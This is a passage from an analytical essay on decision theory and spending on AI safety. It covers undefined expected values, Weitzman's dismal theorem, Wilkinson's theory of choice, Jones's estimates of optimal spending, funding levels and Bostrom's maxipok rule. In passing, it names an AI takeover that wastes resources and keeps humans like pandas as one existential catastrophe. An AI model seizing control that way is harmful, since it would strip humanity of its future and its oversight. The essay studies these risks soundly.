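The obvious objection is that growth has physical limits. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this, and that his model does not require growth to go on for ever, since the clusters eventually die out. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because even if every possible history is finite, the model needs there to be no upper limit on their size. If civilisation can never exceed the roughly 10²² star systems that Forethought thinks humanity could reach, and each can support a limited amount of life for a limited time, the expected value is defined. The expansion of the universe,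 which protects clusters from one another, also puts most of the universe beyond their reach. Wilkinson mentions that our descendants might create new universes, which some cosmological theories seem to allow. The argument then depends on whether it is reasonable to give such ideas a probability of exactly zero, and few physicists would be that confident.

Another objection is that a single event could destroy every cluster at once, such as an exotic physical process that makes life impossible everywhere. More clusters would then give only limited protection. Wilkinson answers that such events may be physically impossible. Even a 1% chance that they are impossible leaves a 1% chance of something like the Aquila game.

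The even split between good and bad lives is also unrealistic, but the expected value would still be undefined if good lives were much more likely. Wilkinson expects future people to aim at happiness more often than misery, and to succeed more often than not. Even a 99% chance of good lives, though, gives 0.99 × infinity on one side and 0.01 × infinity on the other, which is undefined. Only certainty that life would be good could change this, by making the expected value infinite, and nobody who takes seriously the risk of vast suffering from indifference can be certain of that.

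All these replies work because any positive probability is enough. This makes the model's conclusion hard to avoid, but it also suggests that the method of comparison may be at fault. If an idea about cosmology with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true stops expected value theory from preferring a saved life to a lost one, the theory needs to be revised whether or not the idea is true.

### The dismal theorem

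Economists met a similar problem in studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. His "dismal theorem" shows that, under quite general conditions, this amount has no upper limit.

Nobody knows how spread out the possible outcomes are. If researchers knew the spread, and outcomes followed a bell curve, extreme disasters would be too rare to affect the average much. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which reveal little about extreme disasters. They must therefore give some weight to much larger spreads, and averaging over all the possible spreads produces a heavy tail, just as the unknown gap between founding and dying did in the cluster model. More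 data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the more desperate they are. In Weitzman's model, this value rises exponentially with the size of the disaster, while the probability falls much more slowly. Suppose that doubling the size of a disaster makes it 16 times less likely but squares the value of the extra unit. If the value starts at 100, two doublings raise it to 10,000 and then to 100 million. Weighted by relative probability, the three values are 100, 625 and about 390,000, so each larger disaster adds more to the average than the last.

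Weitzman keeps the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they value civilisation at 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. With his risk aversion of 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth roughly 10,000 times as much at the first floor as it is today, and roughly a million times as much at the second. The answer is now finite, but it can depend heavily on the value people place on civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

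The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees with Weitzman that the choice of distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. Nordhaus explains elsewhere that an infinite expected loss comes from combining fat tails with unlimited exposure. The loss from a fat-tailed risk to one industry, for instance, can't exceed what the industry is worth. Weitzman accepts that the problem disappears if we already know firmly that damage is limited, but he thinks climate change could threaten the welfare of the whole planet and has no obvious limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

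Nordhaus's criticism is strong against any claim that catastrophes in general have infinite expected losses. In Jones's model of AI, for example, human extinction is a finite loss because each person who dies loses only the finite value of the life they had left. The criticism is weaker against Weitzman's point about cutoffs. An analyst who cuts off the tail at a convenient place gets a finite answer, but should check whether a different cutoff would reverse it.

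### Choosing without an expected value

Some choices remain easy even when neither option has an expected value. In one of Wilkinson's test cases, someone can save a child's life today without affecting the distant future. The future is an Aquila game either way, but saving the child adds the same small amount of value to every outcome. For any level of value, saving the child gives a higher chance of reaching it. Saving the child is plainly the better option, although we can't show this by subtracting one undefined expected value from the other.

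He uses five such cases to test theories of choice:

- Two breakfast cereals lead to exactly the same prospects, so they should come out equally good.
- Saving a child improves every outcome by the same amount.
- A campaign for better political institutions makes good futures a little likelier and bad ones less likely, without changing the chance of survival.
- A policy makes it likelier that humanity survives to have a long future at all.
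- A policy has several of these effects at once, perhaps helping the distant future at some cost to people today.

Expected value theory can't rank the options in any of these cases, not even the cereals. One extension lines up the outcomes of two options by rank, worst with worst and median with median, and averages the differences. For the child, the difference is the same at every rank, so the average is easy to find. The method also gives the right answers for the cereals and the campaign. It fails when a policy changes the chance of survival, because the differences then have heavy tails in both directions.

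Another extension values an option by the average payoff it would settle on if it were repeated many times. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that this average can be a very poor guide to a single play. The objection matters here because humanity will have only one future. The method also fails to give the Aquila game a value, because the average payoff never settles however many times the game is played.

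Wilkinson's preferred theory leaves out the best 1% and the worst 1% of the distribution and calculates the contribution of everything in between. It then repeats the calculation leaving out only 0.1% at each end, then 0.01%, and so on. Wilkinson calls the limit of these results the invariant value. For the Aquila game, every result is 0 because the two sides match. With the child's life added, the limit is the value of that life.

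If a game is skewed so that good futures are more likely than bad ones, the trimmed result grows about tenfold each time the trimming shrinks tenfold, so it never settles. Wilkinson therefore trims both options by the same amount, takes the difference between them, and follows that difference as the trimming shrinks. This version can rank the options in all five cases. Raising the chance of survival is better if the future is skewed towards good lives, is worse if it is skewed towards bad ones, and makes no difference if the two sides balance exactly.

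Wilkinson defends trimming both ends equally, which may look arbitrary, by arguing that no other way of trimming consistently gives a symmetric prospect the value at its centre. A more serious problem is that his theory violates the principle of independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and some third option C is better than a coin flip between B and C. Most people would find that obvious. He answers that no theory can keep independence here without breaking some other very plausible rule. He may be right, but this shows only that the alternatives have problems too.

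Suppose one policy would certainly save a billion people alive today, and another would raise the chance of a good far future by one in a trillion. If the future is an Aquila game skewed towards good lives, the theory always favours the second policy, because the advantage from the far future grows without limit as the trimming shrinks and eventually exceeds any fixed benefit. Wilkinson calls this result counterintuitive but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will share it. He also warns that more complicated models of the future might produce prospects that even his theory can't rank.

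### Other ways out

One could instead deny that value is unlimited. With both a ceiling and a floor on value, every prospect has an average. With only a ceiling, the bad half of the Aquila game would pull the average down to minus infinity. The main drawback, described earlier for a floor, is that beyond some point even enormous numbers of extra victims make almost no difference. Nover and Hájek also reject restricting decision theory to bounded values. And Weitzman's difficulty returns in a new form, since the average may depend mostly on where someone sets the limits.

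Risk aversion about the total value of the future could also make the expected value defined. It means giving less weight to each additional unit of total value, even when every unit is another happy life. This differs from the curvature in Jones's model, which describes how much a person gains from extra consumption. The weight has to fall quickly. Taking the square root of the total leaves tails as heavy as the Cauchy distribution's, so the average is still undefined, but taking the cube root makes it defined.

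A cube root treats a certain 1,000 happy lives as being as good as an even chance of 8,000 or none (the cube roots are 10 and 20). Many people would accept that much caution about gains. For losses, the rule has to favor gambling, treating an even chance of 8,000 lives of misery or none as no worse than a certain 1,000. Ordinary caution about losses would give the worst futures extra weight and make the bad tail heavier, much as it does in Weitzman's model. The zero point, which could be set anywhere in the earlier calculations, also affects the result now, because the rule switches from caution to gambling there.

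Wilkinson also objects that people normally decide how cautious to be by thinking about simple cases, whereas here they would be choosing an attitude to risk just to make the mathematics work. An earlier draft, *The unexpected value of the future* (2022), notes that this sort of risk aversion may also undermine longtermism, the view that the best options are often those that most improve the far future. Some readers will count that as an advantage.

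The remaining option, which has intuitive appeal, is to ignore very small probabilities, including the one-in-a-billion chance of a cluster model. Philosophers call the opposite policy fanaticism: preferring a tiny chance of something sufficiently good to a guarantee of something modest. The problem with ignoring small probabilities is that they can add up. If a million independent activities each carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%, but someone who ignored each chance separately would ignore the entire risk.

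Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes other problems with avoiding fanaticism. People who avoid it must turn down attractive trade-offs. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide the ranking. Their choices may even depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how things went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than these alternatives. That is a reasonable judgement about consistency, but few people would let a billion others die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormously good outcome, and defenders of a theory that recommends this have to explain why nearly everyone is mistaken.

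Using a threshold also requires choosing a number. In a heavily skewed Aquila game, lowering the threshold from one in a million to one in a billion makes the trimmed total about a thousand times larger. Someone could therefore reverse a decision by changing the threshold, without any new evidence about the future.

### Which problems remain for AI

The probabilities people discuss for AI are mostly not tiny. AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster is 10%, and even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller exercise put it at 0.12%, or about one in 800. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million can still take these risks seriously. Objections to fanaticism therefore don't show that concern about AI rests on a minuscule chance of an enormous loss.

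One person's effect on those risks may still be minuscule. If a donation lowers a 10% risk by one part in a billion, a rule to ignore small probabilities would count against donating if applied to the donation's effect, but not if applied to the 10% risk. Applying the rule to individual effects would also discourage people from voting in large elections, where one ballot rarely decides the result.

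Calculations limited to people alive today avoid undefined averages. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 extra years is an average over possible lifespans, and it is defined because extremely long lifespans are very unlikely. Discounting also makes the average finite in the cluster model. When a cluster is as likely to found another as to die, the 1% annual rate used earlier reduces the average total from infinity to about 100 cluster-years.

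For someone who counts distant lives fully, a moderate probability of catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. A 10% risk leaves a 90% chance of a future that could itself be an Aquila game. An AI that replaced humanity might also spread through space, so the value of even the catastrophic outcome could have heavy tails. That person can still prefer a policy that improves the chance of reaching any given level of value, as saving the child does. AI policies rarely improve the chances at every level, and ranking those that don't requires either a theory like Wilkinson's, which gives extreme priority to the far future, or an alternative with its own drawbacks.

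## Why can influence be valuable when the expected value is unknown?

An action that makes catastrophe less likely is worth the same whether the AI transition is good, bad or neutral on average. Its value depends on how much it changes the odds and on the difference in value between the good outcome and the catastrophe. When that difference is very large, even a small change in the odds can be worth a lot. But a large difference doesn't show that anyone can change the odds, and estimates of how much to spend on trying depend on how much the spending would change them, which nobody has measured.

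### What one percentage point is worth

As before, the transition is worth g − p × (g − b), where g is the value of a good transition, b that of a catastrophe and p the probability of catastrophe. If an action lowers p by d, the transition is worth g − (p − d) × (g − b), which is higher by

Gain = d × (g − b)

The result doesn't depend on p or the baseline. In the running example the gap is 500, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 5 units even though the expected value is 0. Someone who puts the risk at 10% values the transition at 50, and someone who puts it at 40% values it at −100, but both would value that reduction at 5 units. For the pesticide, with outcomes of +10 and −10, the same reduction is worth 0.2 units, 25 times less.

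People still need a view about the gap in value between success and catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth −900 instead of −400, a percentage point of probability is worth 10. For someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, the gap between survival and extinction may be negative. The gap must also be finite, so the formula doesn't directly cover the unlimited futures that Wilkinson describes. But most people who disagree about building advanced AI agree that success would be much better than catastrophe, which gives them a reason to support the same safety measures.

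A safety measure that loses 3 units of value, perhaps by delaying new medicines, is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. The value of actions that improve the futures without a catastrophe is calculated with a different formula. Optimists value these actions more because they think those futures are more likely.

Leverage is how much a given amount of effort changes expected value. For efforts to prevent catastrophe, it is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the difference in expected value between a future without a catastrophe and one with it.

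### A wide spread that nobody can influence

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that has a 20% chance of hitting Earth, and nobody can deflect it. If the outcomes have the same values as in the running example, the standard deviation is again 200, but the leverage is zero. Better telescopes would move the estimate towards 0% or 100% but would not change the asteroid's course.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, describes how the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025, before scientists concluded that it was no longer a threat. Nobody had deflected it, but in 2022 NASA had changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. The ability to deflect asteroids gives people influence over whether one hits Earth, without making an impact any worse or more likely.

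Uncertainty about AI comes from fixed facts, such as how hard alignment is, from choices, and from chance. The risks in this table are invented to show how the three combine. In this example, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and developers are equally likely to be careful or careless.

| Probability of catastrophe | Careful developers | Careless developers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2% | 8% |
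| Alignment is hard | 20% | 50% |

As in the running example, the average risk is 20%. Nobody can choose how hard alignment is, but careful developers face an average risk of 11% and careless ones 29%. That difference of 18 percentage points is worth 90 units, even though the developers' choice accounts for only about 5% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and chance accounts for nearly 80%. So a choice can matter a great deal while explaining little of the spread in outcomes, and a wide spread doesn't imply that anyone can influence the outcome.

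How much someone can influence the transition also depends on their position. The heads of the largest AI companies can decide how carefully their staff work. A citizen of a small country with no AI industry may have almost no way to change those decisions.

A wider spread of outcomes isn't desirable just because it makes influence more valuable. Firefighters save more in a town built of wood than in one built of stone, but that is no reason to build in wood. If the catastrophe were worse, at −900, each percentage point of prevention would be worth twice as much, but the expected value would fall by 100, and it would take ten percentage points of prevention to make up the loss. Mistakes that raise the risk would also do twice as much harm.

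### Four conditions for leverage

High stakes give someone a valuable opportunity only under four conditions:

- Their effort can move the odds.
- They know which actions move the odds in the right direction.
- The effect lasts until the danger has passed.
- Few others are already doing the same work, so the effort adds something that would not have happened anyway.

Falling short on several conditions can remove most of a project's value. Suppose an AI project would ideally lower the risk by one percentage point, worth 5 units. If there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it by the same amount, its expected value is 2 units. An even chance that the effect lasts reduces this to 1 unit, and an 80% chance that someone else would have done the work reduces it to 0.2. This equals the value of a percentage point for the pesticide, so three ordinary doubts cancel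 the AI project's 25-fold advantage.

### Where effort moves the odds most

A week of campaigning can decide a close election but will rarely change the result when polls suggest a candidate has a 95% chance of winning. We can model this simply by assuming that effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds). Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105, which raises a 50% chance to 52.5%.

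| Chance of success before | Percentage points gained | Value with a gap of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1.65 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 1.55 | 7.8 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.5 |

In this model, someone who thinks either doom or safety is 95% likely would expect the same effort to raise the chance of survival about a fifth as much as someone who thinks the odds are even would. Neither has a reason to give up, because raising that chance by half a percentage point is still very valuable when the gap between good and catastrophic outcomes is this wide.

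Pessimists and optimists should choose different kinds of project, though. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of success thirty times would raise a 5% chance to 51%. The average gain would be 1.5 percentage points per addition, three times the gain from the first. Starting from 95%, the same thirty additions would raise the chance to 99.7%, an average gain of less than 0.2 points. A pessimist should therefore favour big, coordinated plans, such as an enforceable international halt, because small improvements achieve little unless many others follow. An optimist can expect the first safety measures to do the most good.

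The reason for someone's uncertainty matters as much as the probability they assign. One person may put the chance of success at 50% because it depends on many decisions that could go either way. Another may be unsure whether alignment is easy, with a 99% chance of success, or almost impossible, with a 1% chance. The same effort raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points in the first person's view and by about 0.1 in the second's, although both forecast 50%.

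The log-odds model is only an assumption, and in other reasonable models influence reduces risk more if the pessimists are right. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its systems, making them safe and serving customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The reduction is 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, whereas the log-odds model gives equal reductions at 25% and 75%.

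Gan's results differ because safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage by the same proportion. In both cases the policy roughly halves the total hazard. An exact halving would replace the chance of survival with its square root, raising a 5% chance to 22% and a 95% chance to 97.5%, so the pessimist would gain seven times as much as the optimist. Gan's hazards are assumptions too. Extreme pessimists may therefore have little leverage or a great deal, depending on whether safety work slightly shifts an almost settled result or removes a fixed share of the danger.

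### Putting a price on the leverage

Charles Jones first asked how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he takes it as given that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He looks for the point at which the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as a dollar of consumption. The benefit of that last dollar of safety spending is the fall in the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of the lives at stake, as in the formula above.

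Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid it. If AI is at least as dangerous, giving up a similar share of GDP might be reasonable. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. People were also responding to deaths they could see, so the pandemic is better evidence that societies are able to give up this much GDP than that they should do so.

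In his next calculation, he again values a life at $10 million, as US agencies typically do when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is at least 5% of GDP a year. Spending that much would be sensible if it removed the whole risk, but it may remove only a little.

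Jones assumes that spending 1% more on safety would lower a 1% extinction risk to 0.9999% or less. That cuts each person's chance of dying by at least one in a million, which is worth at least $10 if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending is therefore worth increasing at least until another 1% costs $10 per person, which happens when the total reaches $1,000 per person. Jones expresses this total as 1.8% of annual consumption.

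Jones's full model assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. It also assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, and it counts only people already alive. Under these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP on AI safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

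| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The extinction risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the eliminable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

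Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%, mostly those in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

### Why the yearly shares look too high

The model seems to count only one year of the cost of ten years of spending. Jones estimates that removing all of the risk that money can remove is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that value, and would remove only two-thirds of that risk.

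If we count the cost of spending in all ten years and keep the other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero, and most of the simulations would also give zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Counting one future generation would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk.

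With the correction, the size of the risk matters much more. AI Impacts' median of 10% would justify enormous spending if all of that risk fell within the next decade, which the survey question didn't specify. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of a disaster milder than extinction by 2050 at only 2%. At that level of risk, the optimal spending on behalf of people alive today is zero under the corrected model.

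The simpler calculation still holds after the correction, but with a lower yearly rate. Its $1,000 per person covers the whole decade, so the yearly amount is $100 per person, or about $34 billion for 340 million Americans. This is about 0.2% of consumption instead of 1.8%.

The two calculations give different results for a 1% risk because they make different assumptions about early spending. In the full model, the first $10 billion removes only about one nine-thousandth of the risk, since Jones assumes that it takes a year's GDP to do much good. The simpler calculation assumes that early spending achieves far more per dollar than later spending, which is more plausible for a young field that presumably hasn't exhausted its cheapest ideas. But nobody has measured the effect of early or later spending. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more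 than a thousandfold) asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys, and added that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

### Would societies pay this much?

Chevalier tests Jones's value of life against what governments pay to prevent asteroid impacts. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion to halve the risk of devastation by asteroids. She calculates that over ten years this lowers each American's risk of death by about 12 in a million, so the country has paid about $0.75 million per life it can expect to save. Jones's model uses $7.5 million, because today's average American will have only about 30 years left to live by the time the danger arrives.

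Her figure is probably too low, because it treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. If we count only asteroids that could end civilisation, the implied value is about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, as Chevalier suggests, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Indifference is unlikely to explain the low value, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 poll thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. Low past spending is evidence about what governments will do, but it doesn't refute Jones's claim about what they should do.

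The economist Danial Lashkari raises a more basic difficulty in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Jones separates spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, but most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. A rule that makes companies test a system for six months costs little in salaries, but the delay may do much more economic harm. Lashkari also notes that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would therefore be comparable, while 15.8% would be far outside normal experience.

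The case is stronger if we count future generations, but it doesn't depend on them. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### What the world spends now

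Spending on AI safety has grown quickly from almost nothing. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. The philanthropic funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave a little over $500 million in 2025, and the bulletin forecasts about $1.8 billion from them in 2026. More than half of that would come from Coefficient Giving. These figures are best guesses and include some double counting.

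Companies' spending is harder to see. Anthropic's draft prospectus does not disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic has reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If that week was typical, Anthropic's safety research used about $700 million worth of computing power a year.

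That figure is very rough because the 6% relies on best-effort labels, as Gan notes, and because it leaves out salaries, which matter since some safety research needs skilled people more than computers. Still, adding it to the philanthropic total for 2026 gives about $2.5 billion, or 0.008% of American GDP. Even if other companies and governments brought the total to $10 billion, it would be less than a third of the $34 billion a year from Jones's simpler calculation, which counts only American lives. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than his minimum of 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

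The work is also becoming less neglected. If each doubling of spending lowers the risk by the same amount, an extra dollar reduces risk only about 1/200 as much when annual spending is $1.8 billion as when it is $9 million. Spending may grow much further. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon spend between $37 billion and $100 billion a year, though only part of that would go to AI safety.

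Safety spending could remain far too low even if everyone agreed that it was worthwhile. A company that diverts staff and computers to safety pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best for itself by continuing, although all would be better off if they slowed down together. He suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. A national tax would improve incentives within one country, but Chevalier warns that other countries could benefit from the added safety without paying for it, or take more risks themselves.

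## Does the case for acting need an all-or-nothing future?

People who want the AI transition to go better can try to prevent a catastrophe or to improve the futures that avoid one. Preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whenever those futures are good on average, even if some are far better than others. The assumption of an all-or-nothing future matters only for the stronger claim that people who care about the long run should work exclusively on preventing catastrophe. The arguments that the future will be all-or-nothing are weak, but improving the futures without a catastrophe may be much harder than preventing one.

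### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Such catastrophes include extinction, but also a future in which an AI takes over, wastes the universe's resources and keeps humans alive only as we keep giant pandas. The rule does not distinguish among the other outcomes, so a future that achieves 60% of what was possible counts the same as one that achieves all of it.

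Ignoring that difference is harmless if Dichotomy is true, meaning that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever we do. Suppose the bad futures are worth between 0 and 1 and the good ones between 99 and 100. Turning a bad future into a good one gains at least 98, while improving a good future gains at most 1. As long as people can reduce the odds of catastrophe, the best actions will nearly always be those that reduce them most. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if futures varied continuously in how good they are.

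*Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, holds that futures do vary in this way. It accepts that reducing existential risk is important but denies that this should be the only priority.

### Existential and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action x into two parts:

Value of x = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

- P_x is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if someone takes action x.
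- P_b is the same probability under the baseline action b, which is to waste the time or money. (Here b is not the value of a catastrophe, as it was in the break-even formula.)
- K_x is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and no catastrophe happens.
- K_b is the expected value of the future under the baseline action if no catastrophe happens.

If catastrophe has a value of 0, the action changes expected value by P_x × K_x − P_b × K_b. Adding and subtracting P_x × K_b splits this change into two parts. The first, (P_x − P_b) × K_b, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, P_x × (K_x − K_b), is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

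In the running example, putting catastrophe at 0 makes a good transition worth 500, and the baseline probability of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. Lowering the risk by one percentage point has an existential impact of 0.01 × 500 = 5, as before. Making the good futures 1% better adds 5 to their value, so it has a trajectory impact of 0.8 × 5 = 4, almost as much. Forethought's suggestions for improving the trajectory include clauses that force states to renew major treaties periodically, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and institutions that stop any one country or company from controlling advanced AI.

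The two kinds of impact can conflict. Suppose small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural diversity and lock in authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the future without a world government is worth 100, then:

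Existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1

Trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The world government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, yet someone who follows maxipok should support it. If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the world government would be the better choice by both expected value and maxipok.

The example depends heavily on the words "at all future times". If the authoritarian government fell after a thousand years and civilisation lasted a billion years, the loss would be 5% of a millionth of the total value, and removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth far more. Trajectory changes can matter as much as preventing extinction only if their effects last about as long.

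### Would surviving societies converge?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. Forethought compares this to gravity. If an object comes close enough to a planet, it falls in or goes into orbit; otherwise it escapes. If morality works like this, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% or more, and hardly any societies would stay in between.

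Economics gives a reason to expect something similar. As people get richer, each extra unit they spend on themselves benefits them less, but they may care as much about the thousandth life they save as about the first. Suppose someone's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of what they spend on themselves, plus a thousandth of what they spend on doing good. To maximise it, they would keep the first 1,000 units and give away the rest, which is half of 2,000 units or 99.9% of a million. In an enormously rich civilisation, even weak altruism could therefore lead people to spend nearly all resources on doing good.

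However, some selfish desires may never fade. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems for their own sake. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once safely ahead, but if many people want this, they will go on accumulating without limit. People may also spend their fortunes on a mistaken moral cause, such as building endless temples to their god. A dictator who never aged might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind.

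A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, suggests that people who want to do whatever is right, whatever that turns out to be, would still converge. They have reason to treat one another's views as evidence, so their opinions should move closer as they share information. Sharing information would not bring together one person who simply wants to help chickens and another who simply wants to help cows. The argument gives some reason to expect open-minded people to converge, but Dichotomy holds only if nearly everyone with power is open-minded or at least gives way to those who are.

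### Would a ceiling on value help?

If value has a ceiling, and a pleasant society of a hundred billion people would almost reach it, most surviving civilisations could end up about equally good. For that to be true, the ceiling has to lie within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most futures to come close to it, but not so low that the present world is already close, because then the long-term future would have little value to add and the case for giving priority to survival would disappear.

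A ceiling on value may also make no practical difference if the universe contains other civilisations. Suppose the value of the universe is w/(w + 1), where w is its total wellbeing, so that value approaches 1 without reaching it. If we are alone, a future with a wellbeing of 9 is worth 0.90, and one with a wellbeing of 99 is worth 0.99, only a tenth more. If civilisations elsewhere already have a total wellbeing of a million, both futures add very little, but the larger one adds almost eleven times as much as the smaller. Someone comparing the two should therefore act almost as if there were no ceiling, because futures of different sizes no longer add nearly the same value.

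The defence also requires a limit on how bad the future can be. Without one, outcomes for surviving civilisations could be spread from excellent to abysmal rather than clustered, and survival could even be bad on average.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining defence of Dichotomy allows for disagreement and does not depend on a ceiling. Forethought calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is the kind of computation that creates the most pleasure per joule. Suppose valorium is more than a thousand times as valuable as the average of the other good things that future people are likely to make. Then a civilisation achieves almost all the achievable value if it fills space with valorium, and almost none if it fills space with anything else.

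Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, so the best ones are vastly better than a random one. This doesn't show that the future is all-or-nothing, because the best arrangements should be compared with what people are likely to make on purpose. Nearly all arrangements also fail to be a working car, but companies that set out to make cars still make them.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though two times is far less than a thousand. But the perceived strength of light and sound rises roughly with the logarithm of its physical strength, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and some evidence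 suggests that pleasure follows a similar rule. Both patterns could be true at once, since holding a newborn child may be many times better than eating ice cream even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

People can also consult their own preferences by imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Ten years contain about 1,200 three-day periods, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as their best moments should choose the three days. Most people would probably choose the ten years or at least hesitate, but they may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Evolution made agony easier to produce than joy, because an animal can lose its whole future in a minute but can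 never gain as much that quickly. Minds designed for happiness might be capable of far better experiences than ours.

Forethought remains agnostic about the claim. That seems right, because nearly all the evidence comes from human minds and the claim is mostly about minds nobody has built.

### What could fill the middle

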